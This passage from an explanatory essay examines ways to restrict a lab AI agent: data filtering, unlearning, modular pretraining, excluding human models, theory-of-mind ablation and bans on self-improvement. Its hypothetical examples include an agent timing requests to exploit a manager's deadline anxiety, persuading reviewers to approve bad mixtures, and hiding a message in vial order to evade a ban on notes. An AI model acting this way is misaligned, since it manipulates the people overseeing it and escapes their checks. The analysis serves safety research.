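The resulting model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered data, including one whose filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It also kept more knowledge of those three subjects than that strictly filtered model did. This matters to a battery company because a filter broad enough to catch stray biology would also remove the chemistry its agent needs. Reaching the same general performance took about 5% more computing.

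In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

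Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each subject its own small module alongside a core that is always active. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the subject modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four subject modules, one training run provides $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations.

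The main model had 800 million parameters. Its core learned from 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and its modules from 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With the module for a subject switched off, the model performed about as poorly on that subject as a model trained without data on it, and its general performance stayed close to normal. Training five separate filtered models for comparison took five times as much computing.

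Each model's score is the fraction of a full training run after which an ordinary model reaches the same prediction error, so a score of 1 is normal performance. In a test with children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on topics it was supposed to keep. It still scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, a topic it was supposed to lose, probably because most of the English in those stories also appears in others. Filtering gave 0.65 on the same topic, so the modules aren't the cause of the high score.

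When only half the training data was labeled, the 800-million-parameter model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering, so missing labels damaged filtering much more. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between removed and retained subjects generally widened with size, although the researchers trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

Roland and colleagues measured only prediction error, and they don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would blur the separation. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Yudkowsky's obstacle still applies in those cases.

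### Removing knowledge after training

Removing a subject from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, would take far fewer resources. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model further so that text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled internal activity while other text produces the usual activity. Circuit breaking, a related method, also diverts the model's internal processing of unwanted text.

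These methods appear to work well under ordinary questioning. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking suppressed knowledge of the biology slightly better than filtering did when they tested with multiple-choice questions, and slightly worse when they scored each answer separately. Both had only minor effects on general ability.

The difference appears when someone trains the model again. Shilov and colleagues measured how much text it took to restore their Wikipedia models' normal performance on biology.

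| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Localizing and deleting biology | 92 million |

Larger models gave similar results. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford found that recovering medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering with blanks as after RMU, but document filtering required only 1.5 times as many as RMU. Roland and colleagues tested another unlearning method, which makes the model's predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible, and found that retraining mostly reversed it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training methods withstood.

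The evidence on scale is more mixed for retraining than for the initial loss. Roland and colleagues found that larger models resisted retraining better, but they used half a million tokens at every size, which is a smaller share of a larger model's training. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining to recover, as a share of their pretraining. Unlearning weakened faster with size than filtering did.

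Retraining can undo some restrictions even when nobody intends it to. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. A company that used unlearning to restrict its agent, and then trained the agent on the company's battery records, might accidentally restore the knowledge it had removed.

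### When the facts are in the prompt

Filtering restricts a model much less when the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read and reason, so they did well when the abstract was in the prompt. The missing facts correspond to the facts about planes in Yudkowsky's example, and the abstract corresponds to the manual.

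Circuit breaking worked better here, since the models had trouble answering even when given the abstract. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no combination protected against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

The same weakness probably affects the other methods. Shilov and colleagues expect it in their localized models but didn't test for it. Switching off Roland's virology module presumably doesn't stop the core from reading a virology paper. Rathi and Radford worry that capable models could learn a missing subject from a few examples found with a search tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and controlling models, also treats online retrieval as a limit on what training alone can guarantee.

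O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model on data that excludes a dangerous subject, then connect it to a database on that subject only for trusted users. They also note that a person who can search for an answer may not need the model's help. That is reassuring about human misuse, but less so about an agent with unwanted aims, because the agent can use what it finds.

A domain restriction therefore depends on the caps on data and reach. With no network and only chemistry papers on its disk, the electrolyte agent has few sources from which to learn the missing subjects. Over 60 days, however, it will also read staff messages, equipment manuals and notes on failed tests. Drexler's resets would erase what it learned from them. But the agent needs the previous day's cycling data, so the company would have to keep that data in a catalogue that accepts only measurements.

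### Admitting only the listed fields

These experiments removed small subjects from models trained on a wide range of other material. The electrolyte agent instead needs to know a few permitted fields and nothing else. This is harder for a language model, because it needs a great deal of general text to learn to use language at all. Roland and colleagues also considered an earlier design with separate modules and no shared core. It performed poorly when some subjects had much less data than others, since each module had to learn basic language from its own texts.

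Their own core learned from web pages, which contain plenty of office politics, and removing the cybersecurity module would leave what it learned from them in place. Filtering the training data may not help much either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Persuasion is probably more like a tendency, because a model can pick it up from almost any text in which someone argues for something.

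The company would do better to divide the work as Drexler suggested. A solver that has learned only from formulas, voltages and test records could choose the mixtures and operate the instruments. A language model without access to the instruments or the sample cabinet could discuss the results with the chemists. The solver would miss clues that appear only in written reports, so it might need more of the 200 samples to find the same electrolyte. The language model would still know a lot about the chemists, and a list of permitted fields couldn't limit that knowledge much because its job is to talk to them.

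## Keeping chosen topics out of the agent's reasoning

A list of permitted fields may not stop a language model from learning about the chemists it talks to, so a designer can instead name the subjects the agent must not think about. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical limit that keeps an AI from modelling some part of reality, or allows it only a restricted class of models there, even if other models would predict better. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to make an AI keep such a limit when it is free to rewrite itself. Minds were the subject he most wanted to exclude, and his behaviorist genie would model them only crudely.

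### Matter without minds

One reason to exclude people from the agent's reasoning is to prevent manipulation. An agent that can predict how the laboratory manager will react to any message can search for one that persuades her to give it a 201st sample. If it models her only as someone who answers requests between nine and five, it can't predict her reactions well enough to do that search.

A detailed enough model of a person might itself be a person. Suppose the agent predicts how a technician would react to a chemical burn by simulating her closely. The simulation might feel pain, and the agent might run and delete it thousands of times. Bostrom calls wrongs of this kind "mind crime". On Arbital, Yudkowsky lists the danger twice, because the suffering could occur in a model of a human or in one of the agent's own internal processes.

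Excluding minds as a topic also excludes AI minds, including the agent's own. An agent that understands its own thinking poorly should find it harder to improve itself, though Yudkowsky expects self-improvement to become only "somewhat less accessible".

A stranger reason to exclude a topic concerns superintelligences that might exist elsewhere in the universe. The agent can't see any, but it could try to work out what they would want from agents like itself. It might conclude that aliens are running many simulations of battery laboratories and rewarding the agents that behave in a certain way. If it thought its own laboratory was probably one of these simulations, it would have a reason to please the aliens instead of the company. Wei Dai similarly worried that aliens inside one of BoMAI's world-models might feed it false predictions. Yudkowsky notes that there are no visible aliens, so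 leaving them out of the agent's reasoning shouldn't disturb the rest of its picture of the world.

Yudkowsky thought that keeping the agent from modelling people and parts of itself might make it significantly easier to build safely, though its designers would still have to get it to accept correction.

### Two ways to build a behaviorist genie

In Yudkowsky's first design, the agent may be able to modify itself, but it monitors its own modelling. When a problem is about to involve modelling a mind, the agent handles it with a special class of approved models. For example, if the agent is predicting when a solvent will arrive and begins to work out why one courier is always late, a detector would interrupt and substitute an approved model, such as "deliveries take two to six hours".

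The detector would have to flag every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model something that humans partly affect, which in a laboratory is nearly everything. The approved models would have to be clearly too simple to be sentient. Yudkowsky considers allowing a richer model of what some of the programmers intend, so that the agent can understand its orders, as long as the model isn't good enough to let the agent manipulate those programmers.

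The design might also need a "nonperson predicate", a test that clears a computation only if it is definitely not a person. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the agent might consider, and possibly every subprogram and self-modification. It would have to resist loopholes and still clear enough harmless computations for the agent to work. The agent's preferences would also have to favor keeping all these safeguards when it rewrote itself.

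The second design is a KANSI agent. Its makers understand its algorithms, so they can build it without much ability to model humans. They then have to stop it from creating human models somewhere else, such as in a program it writes. If people also approve each new subject by hand, they can refuse ever to approve "manipulating the programmers" or "distant superintelligences". Yudkowsky thinks this might mostly keep those subjects out of the agent's reasoning, provided that the agent never gets around the approval process, even unintentionally.

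The drawback is the amount of human review required. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that tries to open a new human-modelling subject once per second, which is 86,400 requests a day. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 720 hours a day, or 90 people working eight-hour shifts, and some of them would start approving requests out of boredom.

### The basement and the number 333

Both designs assume that a topic has a clear boundary. Yudkowsky shows why this is doubtful by asking how to build an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement.

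Suppose the AI has to predict your electricity meter. The appliances upstairs use 300 watts. Something in the basement uses 600 watts half the time and nothing otherwise, so the meter shows either 900 or 300. If $u$ is the power used upstairs and $b$ is the power used in the basement, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is

$$\hat{m} = u + \mathbb{E}[\,b \mid \text{everything else the AI knows}\,].$$

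The last term is the AI's best estimate of the basement's power use, given all its other information. The designer can delete the variable called "basement", but an AI optimizing for accurate predictions will create another with the same values, perhaps called "evening correction". If you also buy potting soil and the basement window glows at night, the correction will help predict your shopping and the light on your lawn. It then functions as a model of your basement, though it technically isn't one. Yudkowsky suspected that many simple attempts at exclusion would end this way.

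His other puzzle is a brilliant mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. It isn't, since 333 = 3 × 111. The designer can easily delete that fact, but the mathematician can recover it in seconds, because the digits add up to 9, which is divisible by 3, so the number is too. The designer could make the mathematician ignore this rule whenever it sees 333. But if someone asks it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), it will get 300 + 30 + 3, which is 333, and learn the factors that way. It would also have to forget that 330 is divisible by 3, because adding 3 gives 333, and it couldn't know that the next prime after 331 is 337.

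Each patch removes a piece of ordinary arithmetic. The alternative is to let the mathematician do all of arithmetic and block only one conclusion. But this requires a detector that recognizes the conclusion however it is expressed, and such a detector already contains the forbidden fact.

Yudkowsky adds that practical exclusions may not need to be this strict, because nobody needs perfect predictions about everything else combined with total ignorance of the excluded subject. In the meter example, the AI could assume that the basement always uses its average of 300 watts. Every prediction would be wrong by 300 watts, which might be acceptable. The designer would have to make the AI accept an error that the AI could easily reduce.

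### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued more broadly that AI safety researchers should put more effort into systems that work well without modelling people, including what people prefer or approve of. Their main argument is that reviewers learn less from reviewing a system if it knows what they like.

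Their example is an AI that designs a city's transport system. If the AI has no model of humans and its design looks good to the planners, that is fairly strong evidence that it is good. If the AI does model humans, it may have found a design that appeals to the planners but doesn't serve the city well. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

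The effect could be large. Suppose the electrolyte agent proposes 100 mixtures, of which 10 would work. The chemists read its written case for each and approve nine of the 10 good mixtures and nine of the 90 bad ones, so half of the 18 approved mixtures are good. Now suppose the agent knows what convinces these chemists and uses it in its arguments. They still approve nine good mixtures, but they also approve 54 bad ones, so only one in seven approved mixtures is good. Training that rewarded approval is enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

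Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system without human models can still mislead its reviewers. If the reviewers reject every design with a visible flaw and have engineers adjust the system, they will gradually select for flaws they can't see. But this pressure acts only once per review, while a system with a human model can apply it throughout its search. A measurement that doesn't depend on human judgment would also help. Persuasion can't change a battery cycler's readings, but the chemists have to choose most of their 200 samples before any cell has reached its thousandth cycle.

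The second argument concerns bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's goal, an AI meant to solve puzzles tries to fail at them, while an AI meant to satisfy people tries to give them what they least want. An agent that knows people well is also close in design to one that manipulates them, so a smaller mistake could turn one into the other. Someone could also extort even an agent with the right values by threatening the people it cares about.

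They also mention mind crime and the chance that predicting a planner requires the AI to run something that itself plans and might pursue its own aims. They thought human models increased this last risk only slightly.

Most practical safety methods at the time used human models. In debate, for example, two AIs try to convince a human judge, and reward learning trains an AI on human feedback. Kumar and Garrabrant admit there are good reasons for this. People usually leave something important out of a written specification, and an AI that understands them can fill the gap. Some tasks, such as designing passenger trains, also involve people by nature. They conclude that designers should decide early on whether to model humans very well or not at all, but they don't claim to have settled which is better.

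### An AI trained only on science

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has described a possible system of this kind called STEM AI. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools to inspect its internal workings and check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. The inspection matters because a system that considers only technical problems could still build another system that considers other topics.

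Hubinger thought STEM AI could be enormously valuable in fields such as protein folding. Its most serious limitation is that it couldn't help people make other AIs safe, because that work involves thinking about humans. It might give the world much better technology for building powerful AIs without making anyone better at controlling them.

Garrabrant later gave a different main reason for avoiding human models. He thought it might become possible to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he was much less hopeful about distinguishing an AI that models its overseer for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate the overseer. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of detecting violations if the rule prohibited all thinking about people rather than only manipulation.

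Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, agreed that human models make manipulation harder to detect, but doubted that avoiding them was the best use of researchers' time. He thought the amount an AI learns about people depends mainly on its job. A system that sells things will learn a lot about people however its makers train it, while one that does physics needn't learn much.

Shah accepted that safety methods can teach an AI more about people. People reveal little about themselves when they judge only whether its answer to a physics question is correct, but much more when they also comment on its reasoning, which is often where the danger is. Without such comments, though, the AI has to search at length for a way to reason, and may end up reasoning in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant regarded these as different kinds of risk and wanted researchers to work on both.

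Shah also expected the protection to weaken as systems became more capable. An AI only somewhat smarter than people, and with no knowledge of them, would probably fail to trick them. A far smarter AI that wanted more resources would have a reason to study the outside world and could quickly learn about the people in it. A battery search needs far less intelligence than that, so this argument supports using the exclusion there.

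### Christiano's deeper fault

Christiano doubted that developers would accept the loss of effectiveness. He also objected on Arbital that the behaviorist genie addressed a problem that was unlikely to arise. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He considered that a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble in another way.

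He has a good point about manipulation. If the electrolyte agent would deceive the manager as soon as it understood her, then it already has a goal it shouldn't have, and only its ignorance keeps it from manipulating her. A single careless memo might teach it enough to start. This design also breaks Yudkowsky's own rule against building an agent that conflicts with its operators.

Some of the other dangers can arise without a bad goal. An agent could want to protect the technicians and still simulate one in pain, because it doesn't realize that the simulation can suffer. An otherwise well-behaved agent could reason its way into obeying imagined aliens. These failures can hardly be called bugs in what the agent wants, but keeping the agent from reasoning about these topics would prevent both.

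Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about bugs is also a partial answer on manipulation. Designers are likely to go through a period when they have mostly solved the problem of control but missed some mistakes, and the same mistake would then do less harm in an agent that knows little about people. This supports using the exclusion as a second layer of protection around a goal that already seems safe. If the agent behaves worse in a test after reading the staff files, the designers should look for the fault, as Christiano would, instead of removing the files and carrying on.

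### Inferring what nobody wrote down

Research on language models has shown that Yudkowsky's basement problem is real, at least in simple cases. Removing every document that states a fact leaves behind documents that only imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could combine such hints to infer the fact.

The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and replaced each name with a label such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, further on thousands of statements about the distance or direction from each hidden city to known ones. No single statement identified the city, since one distance only places it on a circle around a known city. A second distance usually narrows it to two points, and a third shows which of the two is correct. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres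 away and added small errors to the distances, so the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized.

After training on about 5,000 statements of distances per city, the models named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred, for example to pick a typical local food. The prompts contained none of the distances, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning, so someone who read every training document and every answer would not have seen the inference take place.

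In another test, the researchers showed the models the results of individual coin flips. A model needs at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from a GPT-3.5 model's answers which coin it had learned about. In another task, the hidden pattern had no label, much like the unnamed correction in the meter example. The models did poorly on it but beat the baseline.

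GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. They still considered the ability unreliable and thought the models of the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake, because that would require much more complex inferences. They had also built their training data around the hidden facts, whereas ordinary data mixes the hints with a lot of irrelevant material. Both models are now long out of date, so their limitations offer little reassurance about current ones.

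*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the finding to hints from different stages of training. It reports that models use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they see later. It also cites evidence that a model can infer what behavior its developers are training it to show, and can describe that behavior when asked. A company that trained its agent to act as if it knew nothing about the staff might therefore teach the agent that the company wants it to seem ignorant.

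The same paper discusses experiments in which models learned more from sources that had proved reliable than from unreliable ones. An electrolyte agent could learn whose laboratory notes to trust in the same way, which would help with the chemistry but would also give it knowledge about the people who wrote them.

### Removing the ability to model minds

Since facts about people are easy to reconstruct, a designer might prefer to remove the ability to reason about minds, which psychologists call theory of mind. In a typical test of this ability, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The test-taker has to predict where Tom will look first. The right answer is the bowl, because Tom doesn't know Mia moved the keys.

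In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of 20 language models that handle reasoning about beliefs and desires. They compared each model's internal activity on stories that required this reasoning with its activity on similar stories that didn't, such as one about an out-of-date printed bus schedule. They then set to zero the units whose activity differed most, up to 1% of the model's units. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units whose activity differed least.

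Across all the models, zeroing the selected units lowered scores on theory of mind. It also lowered scores on pragmatics, working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. Scores on two basic language tests showed no clear decline. This sounds like what the designer of a behaviorist genie would want, since the model gets worse at reasoning about minds but can still handle ordinary language.

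The effect was much less selective than it sounds. The loss in theory of mind was 0.25 on the researchers' statistical scale, only 0.06 more than in the control, so much of the damage seems to have come from zeroing any units at all. The basic language tests were too imprecise to show that language had suffered less than pragmatics. Removing the units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to remember where things are as they move during a story. An electrolyte agent with the same damage might understand the manager less well and also lose track of which vial is in which test channel.

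A weaker grasp of pragmatics would also cause trouble. If a chemist writes that "it would be nice if this one didn't catch fire", the agent has to realize that she is stating a firm requirement.

A more precise intervention had a similar problem. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) identified the parameters that most affected theory-of-mind answers, excluding any that were important for predicting ordinary text. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters greatly reduced its theory-of-mind score but barely affected its ability to predict text. Random changes had no such effect.

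Most of the models also became worse at copying long sequences and at a broad exam of academic knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the mechanism that encodes each word's position relative to the others. Working out what Tom believes requires tracking which events happened before he left and which happened after, so a problem with handling order can look like a problem with theory of mind. In models that encode word order differently, the researchers found no set of parameters whose alteration clearly harmed theory of mind, and one such model improved.

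These studies measured how models answered questions about short stories and didn't test whether an agent could manipulate its manager. Neither experiment entirely removed the models' ability to understand minds. The results suggest that current language models don't keep this ability in a separate part that can be cleanly removed.

How a model talks could also mislead a designer. Developers often train chat models not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that models attributed more mind to things after researchers removed this safety training. It also reports that this tendency is separate from theory-of-mind ability, both in behavior and in the models' internal workings. An agent that never mentions anyone's feelings might therefore still predict them accurately.

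### People in the laboratory notes

The battery company could begin by removing every name and message from its records, leaving only cell numbers, elapsed hours, voltages and results. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even abstract tasks contain some information about the people who set them, and the remaining records would still contain a good deal of it.

Some of what the agent learns about people is harmless. The logs might show that cells rest for 15 hours after most working days and for 63 hours after every fifth. The agent can't ignore these gaps, because a charged cell keeps ageing while it rests. It will soon learn that someone leaves at five, comes back at eight and takes weekends off, but it needed to know the working hours anyway.

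The differences between cells reveal more. Suppose one technician makes the odd-numbered cells and dries the solvent more carefully, so her cells last 8% longer. To compare two mixtures fairly, the agent has to correct for this. If her advantage shrinks towards the end of each week because she gets tired, a more accurate correction will shrink with it. The agent is then estimating how tired a particular person is, even if it represents the estimate only as a property of odd-numbered cells.

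The agent can learn to exploit the manager's anxiety about a deadline without any concept of managers or anxiety. Suppose that during the first six weeks, she grants four out of 10 requests for extra instrument time. As day 60 approaches, she becomes anxious and grants eight out of 10. The agent records only that requests succeed more often when fewer days remain. If it saves its next 10 requests for the final fortnight, it can expect eight approvals instead of four.

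An approved crude model would treat the chance of approval as the same on every date. The agent would then have no reason to wait, and the company would have to accept less instrument time. The manager could also remove the incentive by allocating all the extra time on the first day, which would leave no later decisions for the agent to influence.

The company can assign mixtures to technicians at random. Careful drying would then help good and bad mixtures equally often, so the agent could average over the difference without learning which technician prepared which cells. Knowing this would still make its estimates slightly more precise, but the benefit would be much smaller. A machine that prepared every cell in the same way would remove most of the remaining benefit.

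Written notes are harder to filter. If a technician writes "repeat this one, I rushed the seal", the agent needs to know that the seal may be bad, but it can also learn from the same sentence that she was in a hurry and that she admits her mistakes.

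## Forbidding self-improvement

If the electrolyte agent records on day 10 that simulations of one solvent keep crashing, it will work better on day 11, so a strict ban on self-improvement would forbid the note. The fifth restriction is meant to keep the agent to the algorithms it started with, so the designer first has to decide which changes would violate that restriction.

### A tool that predicts conductivity

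A good electrolyte carries sodium ions quickly, so the agent needs to estimate each mixture's conductivity. If a careful simulation of one mixture takes two GPU-hours, the whole budget would cover 5,000 of the 85,500 mixtures on the list, or about 6%. The agent instead spends 3,000 GPU-hours simulating 1,500 mixtures and another 100 training a small neural network on the results. The network can then estimate the conductivity of every mixture on the list in minutes. It takes in a recipe and returns one number, and it can't plan, write or operate an instrument.

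Most chemists would call this good practice. Whether it breaks the ban depends on the wording.

| What the ban forbids | Is the predictor allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent's own weights (its network's parameters) | Yes | The agent's network stays as it was. |
| Editing the program around the network | Sometimes | The agent may run the predictor once as a separate file, but may not add it to its permanent set of tools. |
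| Keeping notes from day to day | No | The predictor is a compressed record of 1,500 simulations. |
| Learning better features | No, if the rule covers every network the agent trains | The predictor learns which properties of a mixture matter, and the agent then relies on them. |
| Writing a specialist tool | No | The predictor is exactly that. |
| Training a successor | Yes | The predictor can't take over the agent's job. |

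The ban on notes is too strict, since it would also forbid the log of test results that the agent needs every morning. The ban on new tools is closer to what researchers mean by self-improvement. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes Live-SWE-Agent, a software-repair agent that rewrites the program around its model, mainly its tools, while working on a problem.

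### What an agent can gain with fixed weights

A ban on changing the weights is the easiest to enforce, because the company can keep them in a file that the agent can't write to. But the agent could still change itself in many other ways. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own program while its language model stayed fixed. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the newer system tries each change and measures the result.

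It started with one agent, which had a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round had four steps.

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. The parent studied the logs of its own test results and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent wrote the feature into its own code, which produced a new agent.
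4. The new agent took a coding test, and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, while the first agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best.

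Choosing the best of so many agents by their scores on the same problems probably exaggerates the gain. But the best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it. The changes also helped when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, raising the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent wrote all the changes. Its gains tapered off quickly, so the better agents seem to have been better at improving agents too. This makes sense in a coding system, because rewriting an agent is a coding task. An electrolyte agent that got better at chemistry wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting itself.

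The researchers fixed the model's weights and didn't let the agents change the archive or the way the system picked parents. They ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and little network access, and monitored changes to the agents' code. They found no harmful behavior, but warned that a system selected only for its test scores could amplify other faults from one generation to the next.

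In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed one of the limits by letting agents rewrite the procedure that produces the rewrites. Agents that had practiced reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots then produced better graders of olympiad mathematics. Nearly all of this benefit came from the improved procedure. The agents had added a lasting memory and a way to track their performance, both forms of the note-keeping in the table. The model and the tests stayed fixed, and the paper doesn't claim to show self-accelerating improvement.

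*Hyperagents* distinguishes between doing a task and producing improvements, which suggests a more useful ban. The designer could forbid any change to whatever makes further changes. This would allow the conductivity predictor, because it helps the agent rank mixtures but doesn't help it write the next tool. It would also allow a note about a solvent, but not a note on how to write better tools.

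### An agent that people understand

Yudkowsky's KANSI agent would be under a stricter ban. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a scenario in which the first AI powerful enough to change the world runs on algorithms that people understand and doesn't modify itself extensively. Its advantage might come from a very large computing cluster. Its builders would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was trying to solve. *Task-directed AGI*, also on Arbital, allows such an AI to modify itself "very weakly" if its algorithms and its representations of the world remain mostly known and mostly stable.

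That stability would make the other restrictions easier to keep. Suppose the designer has tied the limit of 200 to the part of the agent's world-model that represents a sample. If the agent redesigned its model to track only volumes of liquid, the limit might no longer refer to anything. Ontology identification, which means working out which parts of an AI's model correspond to the things named in its instructions, is much simpler when the model doesn't change. Reflective stability also matters less, because an agent that never rewrites itself has fewer chances to drop a limit.

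An agent forbidden to modify itself lacks whatever ability it could have gained by doing so. Nobody knew how much that would be, so Yudkowsky couldn't say whether a KANSI agent could be the first to reach a decisive level of ability, even with a reasonable amount of coordination. This was one reason his institute didn't restrict its research to such designs.

A language model with fixed weights provides only half of what Yudkowsky wanted. It doesn't improve itself, and people understand the procedure that trained it, but they understand little of what it learned. Fixing the weights is therefore not enough to let its builders monitor its thoughts.

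### Calculators

Yudkowsky argues that building an AI out of known algorithms, and intending it not to improve itself, may not be enough to prevent self-improvement. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic quickly, but they pursue goals in general and don't always think the way they would like to, so they invented calculators and built them from ordinary materials. An AI with a large gap between how it thinks and how it would prefer to think might also build itself thinking aids.

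The conductivity predictor is a calculator in this sense. If the designer takes away the agent's ability to train networks, the agent could write out a long formula fitted to the same simulations. If she takes away its notes, it could store reminders in the laboratory. For example, it could place 24 vials in a particular order and photograph the rack the next morning. There are about $6.2 \times 10^{23}$ possible orders, so the rack could hold 79 bits, enough for a 16-letter message. Even an agent that isn't rebellious could do this if it looks for ways to remember what it learned and finds the approved ones blocked.

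Yudkowsky thought the builders could supervise such an agent constantly but might still miss some cases, so he wanted research on keeping the gap small. In the laboratory, the company could narrow it by giving the agent a good conductivity predictor on the first day. The agent would then gain much less from building its own, and the chemists would know what was in the one it used.

### Whether self-modification is special

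Christiano thought the whole page "sounds confused". In the comments, he wrote that he saw no meaningful distinction between an AI modifying itself and AI systems designing and building AI. He argued that researchers already used powerful software to develop AI, and that this software would improve until human involvement no longer helped. If people could control a KANSI agent, he didn't see how self-modification would change the nature of the problem.

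Christiano then tried to reconstruct what worried Yudkowsky. AI systems might become extremely good at making AI more capable but be much less helpful in making it controllable. People would then have to find a method of control that kept working on each new generation, or develop AI slowly without using AI to design it. As with the behaviorist genie, Christiano didn't expect developers to accept the loss, and he considered the slow approach "clearly doomed" unless the world became convinced that the situation was extraordinarily dire.

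An AI might also design new AIs that nobody had asked for. Christiano replied that people have already lost once their AI is doing things they don't want. The extra danger from new AIs would matter only if progress were extremely fast. In that case, a careful project that had stopped all outside competitors might still produce some internally, which could hide or become powerful before anyone reacted.

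Yudkowsky answered that this was the kind of scenario that worried him. He compared making AI capable to fueling a rocket, and thought aligning the rocket was harder. His example was Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that managed some self-improvement but left every problem of control to Lenat. He expected AI systems that create other AI algorithms to help "not at all" with alignment.

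On this view, KANSI is useful if people reach AGI before designs that nobody understands offer a huge advantage. A well-funded organization could then run known algorithms on vast computing power and keep up with a smaller, less careful rival. It could also monitor the AI's thoughts without first working out how to keep them readable through many rounds of self-improvement. Yudkowsky accepted that one could describe an ordinary neural network in training as "improving itself", but training doesn't change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it.

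Christiano was not convinced by "not at all". He agreed that researchers can test whether an AI has become more capable but may have to ask a person whether it has become better controlled, which could make human judgment the bottleneck. He also granted that many rapid design changes would make control materially harder, and that keeping the same design for longer could help. But he regarded this as a modest gain in safety that would reduce effectiveness, not a difference in kind.

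Their disagreement depends on how evenly AI speeds up the two kinds of work. Suppose each new generation of AI takes two years of capability research and two years of control research. If AI makes both kinds eight times faster, each takes three months and neither falls behind. If it makes capability research eight times faster but control research only twice as fast, a new generation arrives every three months, but the control research for each one takes a year. After one year, there are four new generations and the researchers know how to control one of them. Christiano would answer that much of the work on one generation carries over to the next. If three quarters of it carried over, the researchers would keep up.

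Drexler reached a conclusion close to Christiano's through different reasoning. His *Reframing Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, states in its headings that automating research is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI keeps accelerating AI progress. The headings add that agents which transform themselves have "no natural role" in it. If he is right, banning agents from rewriting themselves would not block the main path to an intelligence explosion.

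### AI research done by AI

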